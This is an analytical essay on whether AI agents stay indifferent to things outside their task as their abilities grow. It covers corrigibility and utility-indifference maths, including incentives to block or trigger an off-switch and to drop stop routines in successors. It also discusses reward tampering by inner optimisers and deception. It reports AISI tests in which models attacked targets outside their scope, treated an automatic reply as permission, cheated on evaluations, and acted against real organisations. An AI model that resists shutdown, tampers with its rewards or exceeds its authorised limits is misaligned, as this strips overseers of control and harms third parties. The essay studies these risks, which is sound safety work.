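The agent might also remove the exclusion itself. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a system whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, to protect it from their influence. The system notices the block and correctly suspects that its makers put it there. But it can't rule out that a hostile superintelligence posing as them did, and because it cares about its makers, it removes the block. The author admits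 there are obvious objections to generalising from this one scenario, but the system in it has a reason to want the missing knowledge and becomes able to get it. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this problem, since a stable exclusion would require a system that doesn't want to model the excluded part. The incapacity would then last only because of what the system wants.

### Able and concerned, but not acting

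The third premise is too simple, because an agent may lose more by acting on a concern than it gains. For instance, the robot that subtracts only half a point for a broken shelf knowingly takes route A. Growth in ability can reduce that loss. If the robot got a padded bumper that protected the shelf on route A but slowed it down by a tenth of a parcel, it would value route A at 9.9 with the bumper and 9.5 without it, so it would use the bumper.

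An excluded channel is another exception. The ignorant chess program has the goal of winning, but more knowledge wouldn't give it a reason to protect that goal.

Agents also fail to use abilities they have, as most of the language models that built towers of blocks did. These lapses may themselves be a kind of incapacity that growing ability will remove, as someone who expects the third premise to hold for more capable systems could argue. The world-model theorem doesn't support this further prediction, because it doesn't establish that an agent uses its model.

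### When the agent has no settled attitude

The argument's conclusion covers agents with a latent concern and agents that are indifferent, but an agent may be neither. Suppose a robot with no concept of damp learns what counts as a good delivery from recordings in which every parcel that arrived upright also arrived dry. If it later gets a humidity sensor and the roof starts to leak, what it learned may not determine whether it cares about keeping parcels dry.

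The robot might now count a delivery as good if the parcel is upright, and leave parcels standing under the leak. Or it might require parcels to be dry as well, and move them. Both rules fit everything it has learnt. If it had already stored one of them in some form, its attitude to damp parcels was settled but hidden. But if nothing in the robot determined how to rank damp parcels, its attitude will depend on how it extends its old objective to the new concept.

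BoMAI's two models of reward are a similar case, except that the uncertainty is about how the world produces reward, not what the agent wants. The operator's number and the number in memory were always the same, so the agent's past behaviour could not show which it would pursue if they differed. Cohen and colleagues had to design the prior to favour the answer they wanted.

Yudkowsky's test gives no definite result for the robot with the new sensor, because designers would first have to decide what it would want once it knew about damp. They could give one copy the sensor and watch what it did, but a second copy that first encountered damp parcels in different circumstances might extend its objective the other way.

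## Whether indifference lasts as ability grows

The argument that an agent's indifference lasts longer than its inability to act relies on the assumption that greater ability doesn't by itself change what the agent's objective depends on. But a more able agent finds new uses for things, builds successors and revises the concepts that define its goal. Any of these could lead it to act on a variable it used to ignore.

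### New uses for old things

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Later writers called the idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals converge on the same means. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro describes a robot that only wants to play chess but would steal resources, copy itself onto other machines and resist anyone who tried to turn it off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such a robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

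The chess program was fully indifferent to whether its spectators enjoyed the game. Suppose now that it wants to win as many games as it can this season, and that its club spends the ticket money on faster computers. The program's diagram already contains a path from its moves to the spectators' enjoyment, and another from ticket sales to its wins. One new arrow joins them:

$$D \to \text{enjoyment} \overset{\text{new}}{\longrightarrow} \text{ticket sales} \to \text{computing power} \to \text{wins}$$

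The program may now have a reason to play flashy sacrifices in games it is sure to win, though its objective still depends only on wins.

If happy spectators had always bought more tickets, the program ignored their enjoyment only because it was unable to act on it. But if the club started selling tickets only this year, the program was fully indifferent until then. A more able program could also make that change itself, by learning to sell tickets. Even a perfect diagram of last year's chess club would not have included the arrow from enjoyment to ticket sales.

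In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that acts in many separate regions of the universe and is terminally indifferent to some of them. They prove that the agent can add a project in such a region to its plans without losing utility if it can spare the resources the project borrows and the project returns them all. The agent gains utility if the project also yields extra resources that it can use elsewhere.

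For example, suppose a robot has 5 units of energy, uses one for each parcel it sorts and is indifferent to the meadow next door. Solar panels on the meadow would take 2 units to build and would produce 6. The robot could then sort 9 parcels instead of 5, so it covers the meadow with panels. It would do the same even if it valued the bare meadow as much as sorting 3 parcels.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite several people who expect capable agents to be less inclined to seize resources. Some argue that trade and cooperation are also useful to almost any agent, and one thinks resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. In the model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trade than by force, and abundance elsewhere doesn't protect a region that takes few resources to use. But the model unrealistically assumes that the agent finds the best of all feasible plans,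 and that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources.

The threat also depends on what the agent's objective covers. Omohundro's claim is about "almost all goals", and new resources would hardly help with some goals. The single-parcel program can't use computing power that arrives tomorrow. An agent that scores only its own output and ignores the consequences has no use for resources.

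### Successors that need not be indifferent

Omohundro also gives a reason to expect indifference to last. An agent will usually want to keep its utility function, because a future self with different goals would serve its present ones poorly. (The theorem about realistic agents makes this precise.) He allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to the function stored inside the agent. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Or an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, so that others believe its threats. In this last case, an agent that was indifferent to a rival's suffering could make itself care about it.

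Even without these exceptions, an agent protects its indifference only when losing it would leave the agent with less of something it cares about. The indifferent robot would refuse to start caring about shelves if caring about them would make it take route B and move 9 parcels instead of 10. If it could move 10 parcels by either route, it would have no reason to refuse.

Designers face the same difficulty when they try to make a system indifferent to its off-switch. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone who watches an AI system and keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the system if it misbehaves. A very capable system could take control of the detonator or the person, so he considers making it indifferent instead. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for such a system. It shouldn't want to stop anyone from pressing the switch, it shouldn't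 want to make anyone press it, and it should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself.

The simplest approach is to give the system a fixed reward for shutting down. If it expects to earn 60 points by working and would get 60 for shutting down, it has no reason to prefer either. But if a better world model raises its expected earnings from working to 90, it can gain 30 points by blocking the switch. If they fall to 40, it can gain 20 by getting someone to press the switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove that a reward that is too low or too high creates these incentives, and point out that an agent could lose its indifference by winning the lottery.

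They therefore examine a variation on Armstrong's technique in which the payment changes with the agent's prospects. The agent takes an action $a_1$, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

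$U_N$ is the agent's normal goal, and $U_S$ rewards it for shutting down. The correction $f$ adds the value the agent would have expected from normal work and subtracts the value it expects from shutdown. The expected value of $a_1$ is therefore the same whether or not somebody presses the button. Since $f$ doesn't depend on the second action, the agent still does best to shut down after a press. By Theorem 4, it won't accept even a small loss of utility merely to change the probability of a press.

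It won't pay anything to keep its successors obedient either. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and a routine that stops the machines when someone presses the button would cost it 1 point of normal work:

| | With the stop routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| $U_S$ if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction $f$ | 99 | 1,100 |
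| Total utility if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the routine, no matter how likely a press is. Under $U_S$, machines that don't stop are a disaster that loses 1,000 points, but the correction grows by 1,001. This cancels the loss and adds the one point saved on normal work.

According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. Designers could instead make the agent care about its successors' obedience, but they would have to decide how much. An agent that valued obedience above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

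New abilities expose another flaw in the construction. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it learns to build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although this has no effect on the coin. Before it could build arms, it would have seemed indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened without a press might fix this, but they leave the details to future work.

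### Bargains across time

A myopic agent may give up a present reward for the benefit of later steps even if it gives later rewards no weight. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that earns an agent 1 point when pressed but costs the agent at the next step 10 points. An agent's reward therefore depends on its own choice and on its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
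|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

An agent that treats its predecessor's choice as settled will press, because pressing gains a point in either column. But if it knows that the agents at all the other steps reason exactly as it does, it might refrain, because either all the agents press and get −9 each, or they all refrain and get 0. It still cares only about its own step's reward, so its indifference to later rewards has lasted, but it no longer behaves as its designers intended.

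In a similar case, an agent suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to create it. The agent can give up 1 point to give the predecessor 10, and might do so to improve its chances of existing.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving agents a "dumb decision theory" that would rule out these bargains. Such an agent would cheat on them, never doubt which agent it was and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements, but the post argues that agents following it would have a reason to modify themselves, because they do worse on many problems than agents that bargain.

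Demski also thinks agents naturally tend to modify themselves towards dynamic consistency, meaning that their later choices agree with what they wanted earlier. The hyperbolic discounter, for example, would like to stop itself from taking the smaller reward at step 2. Omohundro expects a similar pressure against inconsistent preferences in general. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and other people could make money from her. Evolution and markets remove only weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, but Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would look for all its weaknesses.

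This pressure is weakest on the most myopic agents. An absolutely myopic agent gives later rewards no weight, so it gains nothing by controlling a later decision. The same reasoning applies to an agent that follows causal decision theory, if changing itself would bring benefits only at later steps.

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks a common training method rewards agents for refusing such bargains if the training includes similar situations. The commenter is less confident that agents won't modify themselves, because long-term values seem likely to prevail when an agent reasons for long enough. That worry assumes the agent already has some long-term values.

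### Goals that move to a new concept

A richer world model might change an agent's objective directly. A commenter under *Partial Agency* imagines a question-answering AI system whose world model labels "accurate answers" as its goal. During training, the computer running the system stores the correct answer to each question in memory. At first the system's world model does not include this memory, but as the system learns more about itself, it forms a concept of the stored answer. Because the stored answer always matches the accurate one, the system links the two concepts. The label might then spread to the stored answer, or move there entirely. The system, previously indifferent to the memory's contents, would then have a reason to tamper with them.

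This case differs from that of the robot that had never encountered damp parcels, because the question-answering system had a settled goal before it learnt the new concept. The commenter thinks the shift could happen even after training had ended. If training continued, the commenter would certainly expect it, because some of the stored answers would be wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stored answers are wrong. A system that aims for accuracy matches at most 990 of them, while one that aims to match the stored answers can match all 1,000, so training favours the second.

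Another participant in the discussion doubted that training would produce a system that cared about the computer's memory. He expected training to find goals that are simple to specify from the system's input, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA. If he is right, the system is less likely to care about the memory at the start, but it could still come to care later, when it already has the complicated concept that goal requires.

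Omohundro's argument about preserving goals offers a better reply, at least for some systems. He compares a chess robot whose goal is to win games with one whose goal is to increase the number in its internal record of wins. The second would simply change the number, but the first would have no reason to, even if the record had always been correct. The first would also try to stop its goal from moving from the games to the record, but only if it foresaw that this might happen, and the label in the commenter's example might move as a by-product of ordinary learning. The commenter calls this kind of failure "realistic or even likely" in future advanced AI systems, though whether the label moves probably depends on how the system works.

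### Skill and concern

An agent may also start to care about distant effects because it has become good at producing them. Hubinger has discussed a model whose only goal is to imitate a particular person, such as himself. To imitate someone who makes long-term plans, the model must understand such plans. A critic replied that even if training rewards only the task in front of a model, its objective, behaviour and reasoning may all involve distant effects. The critic thinks a model that reasons well about distant effects will by default come to pursue some of them, and will then almost certainly be deceptive.

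Hubinger agreed that a useful myopic agent would have to understand long-term reasoning fully. He accepted that such an agent might come to value distant effects by default, but denied that it had to. People often understand plans they don't share. For instance, a chess commentator can explain how Black should attack while hoping White wins.

The critic's stronger point is that a network already able to plan for distant effects may need only a small change to start planning for its own purposes, and its training may do nothing to prevent that change. Hubinger granted that this was the hardest part of his proposal. Neither offered experiments, so it remains unclear how often learning to plan for distant effects changes what a model cares about.

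### Small errors in choosing successors

The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its original aims assumes that it always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if its choices can be slightly worse than the best. They consider an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor of $\gamma$. At the start, its plan may be worth up to $\epsilon$ less than the best one. By Theorem 7, the expected value that it loses from step $t$ onwards, compared with keeping its original policy, is at most

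$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent could earn from that step onwards. The first term grows exponentially because the agent discounts later losses. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and the agent considers installing a successor that will work perfectly for 66 steps and then spend all its time rearranging shelves for no reward. From step 67, this loses everything the agent could have earned, which is worth 10. Seen from the first step, the loss is worth only

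$$10 \times 0.9^{66} \approx 0.0096$$

This is within the permitted error, so the agent may install the successor, even though it never cared how the shelves were arranged.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with agents that always choose the best action given slightly wrong knowledge. In the table, $\gamma^*$ is the correct discount factor, and $k = -1/\log_2\gamma$ is roughly the number of steps that carry half the total weight under the agent's own discount factor $\gamma$.

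| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Example with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Does the limit grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | $\min(\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\, 1/(1-\gamma))$ | 0.01 at step 1, 0.68 at step 41, 10 at step 67 | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 out of 10 | No |
| Wrong beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))$ | 1.65 out of 10 | No |
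| Too much discounting | About $(2\gamma^{*k} - 1)/(1-\gamma^*)$ | About 87 out of 100 if $\gamma^* = 0.99$ | No |

The first three examples use an error of 0.01. Errors in knowledge can cause large losses, as the last row shows, but they don't build up through self-modification, because the agent never installs a successor that it considers worse.

These limits describe the worst case and are not predictions. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at every step and that nobody corrects it. They also leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself. Growing ability may also help if it makes the agent's choices more accurate, and this kind of deterioration disappears when $\epsilon$ is zero.

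Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and the same error, the agent could lose everything by step 9. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the agent would accept almost any successor, because it gives almost no weight to the successor's future failures.

### Which indifference lasts

Despite these objections, new abilities will give a fully indifferent agent no reason to influence a variable, as long as its objective stays the same and its decision rule counts only what its actions cause. Full indifference means that nothing in the agent's objective depends on the variable, through any path that exists or that the agent could create. An agent that is only terminally indifferent may gain a reason to influence the variable by finding a use for it.

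These conditions are hard to satisfy all at once. A robot that counts the parcels it will move over many years has a good reason to protect its objective, but it also has years to find a use for shelves. The single-parcel program has little use for anything beyond the parcel in its gripper, so it has much less reason to interfere with the off-switch. But it would also have no reason to refuse a new objective that took effect with the next parcel, so its indifference would last only if the designers kept its objective in place.

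## Four cases: chess programs, predictors, natural selection and AI agents in tests

Chess programs have become much stronger since the 1950s without showing any tendency to influence what happens off the board. A sceptic could object that any partial agent that looks stable is just too weak to be anything else. That objection is roughly half right about chess programs, and it applies to the other three cases below to different degrees.

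| System | What it ignores | Can it model or affect this? | Does its objective depend on it? | What would more ability do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Everything off the board | It can't model it | Not in the way it computes its score | Nothing, within the same design |
| Predictor | Its influence on later questions and on its own marking | A capable one might | Training gives it little reason to, but the result may differ | Depends on what training produced |
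| Natural selection | What a gene's spread does to the population | It affects this but models nothing | It has no clear objective | Selection stays the same, but organisms may act on it |
| AI agent in a test | The limits of its task | Yes | Partly, to judge by its behaviour | Violations rose, for reasons that remain unclear |

### Chess programs

A traditional chess program generates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to some depth $d$. It scores each final position with an evaluation function $e$, which counts such things as pieces and the safety of the king. It then works backwards, assuming that each player chooses what is best for that player:

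$$v_0(s) = e(s), \qquad v_d(s) = \max_m \left[-v_{d-1}(s_m)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a position and $s_m$ is the position after the legal move $m$. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

A typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means examining about 1.5 million positions. Without shortcuts, a computer would have to be about 1,200 times as fast to look two moves further in the same time. Programmers can also improve the evaluation function. Neither improvement changes what $s$ contains, which is the pieces, their squares and a few facts such as whose turn it is. Because $s$ doesn't record whether the computer is plugged in, no amount of searching will produce a plan that involves the plug. Programs that learn their evaluation function by playing against themselves have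 the same limit, because their only input is the board and nothing off the board affects their training games.

A strong chess program comes close to full agency within the game, because it can simulate the game from outside, as Alexei does with his video game. It is a weak agent only when judged by how it can act in the wider world, which it was never built to do.

It is harder to say whether the program is also indifferent to that world. If someone switches it off mid-game, it loses on time. If its objective is to win real games, it therefore has a latent concern for the switch, as it had for its opponent's resignation. But the program ranks its moves by $v_d$, which depends only on the position and the rules, so a move gets the same score whether or not the staff are about to turn off the power.

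Suppose the designers add a model of the room. Move A wins 60 per cent of games that reach the end, but leads to a long game, with a 20 per cent chance that the staff will switch the program off first. Move B wins 55 per cent of games and finishes before closing time. If the designers score moves by results in the real world, A is worth $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, less than B's 0.55, so the program plays B. It would also have a reason to keep the staff away from the switch. If the designers keep scoring moves by legal play alone, the program still plays A and doesn't use the new model. Both versions evaluate every position on the board as the original program did. The original design therefore left open how the program would treat the switch, as with the robot that had never come across damp parcels.

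Chess programs are stable, but this depends on programmers making them stronger without having them represent more of the world. We can therefore infer little from their stability about systems that improve by doing so, such as Omohundro's chess robot, which would steal resources in order to win.

### Predictors

In supervised learning, a network answers questions whose correct answers are known, and training adjusts it to reduce its loss, a penalty for inaccurate answers. Suppose the network's answer to one question could make the next question easier. The network could then accept a small penalty on the first question to avoid a larger one on the second, but Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that training tends not to produce this behaviour.

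When the network answers the second question well, training strengthens the parts that produced that answer. It does not specially strengthen the parts that made the question easy, and it has already weakened them for spoiling the first answer. Manipulation could survive if the same parts did both jobs. But other parts that answer the easy question equally well would also be strengthened, without having been weakened for the first answer. Demski compares these other parts to parasites and says that the manipulating part may not "make rent". Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly credits earlier actions with later rewards.

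He makes the same argument about Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well. Suppose questions come in pairs, and the hypothesis with more than half the weight determines the published answer. A manipulative first answer makes the second question easy for every hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Probability it gives the right first answer | Probability it gives the right second answer | Product |
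|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Parasite, while the manipulator is in charge | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Parasite, once the manipulation has stopped | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

With each pair of questions, the parasite's weight grows by a factor of $0.72/0.45 = 1.6$ relative to the manipulator's. If the parasite starts with 1 per cent of the weight and the manipulator with 99, the parasite has the larger weight after ten pairs. The manipulation then stops, and the system's score per pair settles at 0.40, below the 0.45 it would have scored if the manipulator had stayed in charge. The system therefore ends up ignoring an influence that would have improved its results.

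The argument is informal, and Demski asked whether anyone could make it precise. It is also about where training ends up. Hubinger pointed out that far-sighted agents may be simpler programs, and Demski conceded that manipulators might be common in practice, even if they would eventually lose.

A more important exception is an inner optimiser, which is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Demski notes that all the credit may then flow through this one structure. Its rivals can't live off its strategy because they know too little to exploit it. Such parasites can hold manipulation back only while they are clever enough to profit from it, so a more capable system might escape the mechanism that kept it partial.

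Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that a system could cause trouble without looking beyond the present question. The computer calculates the loss by comparing the network's answer with a stored answer. Suppose that training produces an inner optimiser whose goal is a low number in the memory location where the computer records the loss. It would answer many kinds of questions well, because that is the easiest way to achieve its goal. Once it understood the computer well enough, it might take control and overwrite the number. On this view, the system changes its answers to fit the facts only because its answers are easier to change. It already cares about the memory but cannot yet tamper with it. Demski agreed that this was possible and concluded that myopia might be a weaker condition than directionality.

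Hubinger said he would be "very surprised" if an inner optimiser did this, because he expected training to find simpler goals than one about a memory location. He thought systems with these simpler goals would basically never tamper with their rewards. A deceptive system might, but he treated that as a separate problem.

Wei Dai replied that if the training questions were varied enough, a system with a simpler goal would score worse than one that cared about the recorded loss. With enough computing power, continued training should therefore eventually produce a system that cares about the loss, although he thought a deceptive system might well appear first. He and Hubinger disagreed mostly about how far training would go, and neither offered an experiment. Wei Dai's argument is stronger for very capable systems trained for a long time, and Hubinger's for systems that stop training early.

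A weak predictor that can't represent its own computer will leave the memory alone whatever its goal is. A long record of accurate answers doesn't show that a strong predictor is indifferent to the memory, because Wei Dai's inner optimiser would have the same record until it found a way to change the memory.

### Natural selection

A commenter under *Partial Agency* suggested that evolutionary algorithms would not be short-sighted in this way. These algorithms keep a population of programs, copy the ones that score best and make small random changes to the copies. He argued that a program that made later tasks easier would score better on them and so be copied more. He later withdrew the argument. If all the programs face the same tasks, making later tasks easier helps every program equally, including those that did nothing to bring it about.

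The result depends on who gets the benefit. In Krueger and colleagues' simple tests, for example, learners mostly stopped cooperating once context swapping gave the benefit to another learner.

Demski describes natural selection as partial for a similar reason. Selection favours genes that give their carriers an advantage over others, so a gene can spread by lowering its rivals' rate of reproduction as well as by raising its carriers' own. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a population carries a gene for hoarding food. For simplicity, the organisms reproduce by copying themselves. Those without the gene leave $1.2 - 0.4p$ offspring each, and carriers leave 0.1 more. The average number of offspring is then

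$$\bar{w} = 1.2 - 0.4p + 0.1p = 1.2 - 0.3p$$

Carriers always do better than their neighbours, so the gene spreads. The population grows by 20 per cent in each generation when nobody has the gene, but once everybody has it, the population shrinks by 10 per cent in each generation and eventually dies out. Selection responds to the 0.1, the direct advantage of carrying the gene. The loss of $0.4p$ falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so it doesn't affect which become more common.

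This case has the same structure as that of the baker who counted only the direct effect of baking more. Demski says that selection depends on how a gene does in a population that stays roughly fixed during an organism's lifetime, and not on how the gene changes that population as it spreads. He thinks the damage is usually limited, because a gene can't easily harm organisms that don't carry it, and other organisms usually have countermeasures. He offered this as an illustration of partial agency and cited no biological data.

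It isn't clear that selection has an objective. Demski says that because of these effects, one can't exactly think of evolution as optimising something. Selection can certainly affect the size of the population, but it has no world model to predict the decline and no ranking that places a larger population higher. The closest match is an excluded channel, since selection acts on one effect of a gene but not the other.

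Natural selection wouldn't start to protect populations if it had more of the same kind of power. A larger population has more mutations, so it would tend to produce the hoarding gene sooner.

Natural selection does not take the fate of populations into account, but it produced people who can foresee that fate and care about it. Demski's condition, that the rules of the game stay intact, can fail because humans are intelligent enough to change the rules. If people discovered a hoarding gene among themselves, they could work out its consequences and agree to share food. They would then be acting through a channel that plays no part in the process that produced them.

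But people haven't become full agents on behalf of their genes either. Many use contraception, which they probably wouldn't do if they wanted as many descendants as possible. People use their abilities for their own aims, some of which have little to do with reproduction. By analogy, a training process might remain a partial agent indefinitely and still produce a full agent, which wouldn't necessarily pursue what the training rewarded.

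### AI agents in tests

Recent tests of AI agents seem to offer more direct evidence about what happens when ability grows. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). AISI gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra and two older models difficult cybersecurity exercises and told them which parts of a network they could attack. Other language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so the agents couldn't harm anyone. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block attacks.

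The researchers counted how often a model went on, without being asked, to attack open-source software outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs before its public release. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did so, though Souly and colleagues tested that model on fewer scenarios. These figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour. They may also understate how often the models would attack in the same scenarios with more time, since some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying.

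GPT-6 Astra could represent the limits of its task. It often discussed them in its written reasoning, and it sometimes attacked a target after concluding that the target was off limits, so ignorance can't explain those runs. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to violations in early testing, it asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the same automatic message, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as consent. The two older models never asked. An agent that was fully indifferent to the limits would have had no reason to ask, unless it thought permission would be useful in some other way.

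The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent fits the prediction that incapacity ends as ability grows. Perhaps Sol would have attacked outside targets just as readily, but it seldom thought of doing so or seldom got far. The rise also fits a change in willingness. A model must notice the option, decide to pursue it and then carry it through, so

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{pursues} \mid \text{notices}) \times P(\text{carries through} \mid \text{pursues})$$

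The first and last factors depend mostly on the model's ability, and the middle one depends mostly on what the model is willing to do. The three probabilities in each row of the table are invented, but their product matches the published rate.

| What changed | Model | Notices | Pursues | Carries through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | Sol | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 6.3% |
| | Astra | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 29.2% |
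| Willingness only | Sol | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 6.3% |
| | Astra | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 29.2% |

Both kinds of change may well have occurred. The gap in ability is large. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, describes a simulated company network into which nobody had deliberately built a way. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, while Sol failed every time, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports. (A set-up error gave the two Astra models more access at the start than the researchers had intended.)

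OpenAI says it also changed how it trained GPT-6 Astra, from the data used in the first stage to the way it graded the model during reinforcement learning. It intended these changes to improve the model's behaviour, and in tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions. If the new training did make Astra less willing to break limits, its greater ability must have more than offset that in AISI's scenarios. But the same training can improve a model's behaviour in office work and worsen it in a hard security exercise.

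Some changes in training may affect ability and willingness together. In September, OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably keep to its authorised limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had to balance persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A model that gives up early solves fewer problems and breaks fewer rules, so persistence doesn't clearly belong in either column of the table.

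Astra may also have been better at recognising a simulation and taken its limits less seriously for that reason. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the rise, but they doubt it explains all of it, because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Its claims to have spotted a simulation were not always sound either. In one run it called a 64-character string fake because it mistakenly thought the string had 63 characters.

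Agents have also crossed such limits outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, and Sol took the other two. AISI has found no resulting harm, and it can't yet say to what extent the agents believed their targets were real.

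According to AISI, the agents did these things to complete the task. Some had wrongly inferred from their instructions that no permitted solution existed, but others went outside the permitted limits even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. In such cases, outside software becomes useful to an agent that may have had no interest in it before. The spectators' enjoyment came to matter to the chess program in the same way, and this change can happen while the agent's objective stays the same. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating in evaluations, not only the newest, tried to cheat.

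Comparing successive models can't separate these explanations, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. Even unchanged behavior is hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run in the December test took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models behaved similarly in most alignment evaluations. This could mean that greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to more violations. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, so its behavior in tests may be a poorer guide to its behavior elsewhere.

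A cleaner comparison keeps the model the same and changes one thing. Souly and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-6 Astra's instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios most prone to violations, attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The model's abilities and training were the same, so the drop shows that its choices depend partly on what it has been told about the limits. A corresponding experiment for Sol would supply the missing ability in a simulation, by pointing out the option and helping with the steps where Sol usually fails. If Sol then attacked about as often as Astra, its better record would have been due mostly to lack of ability.
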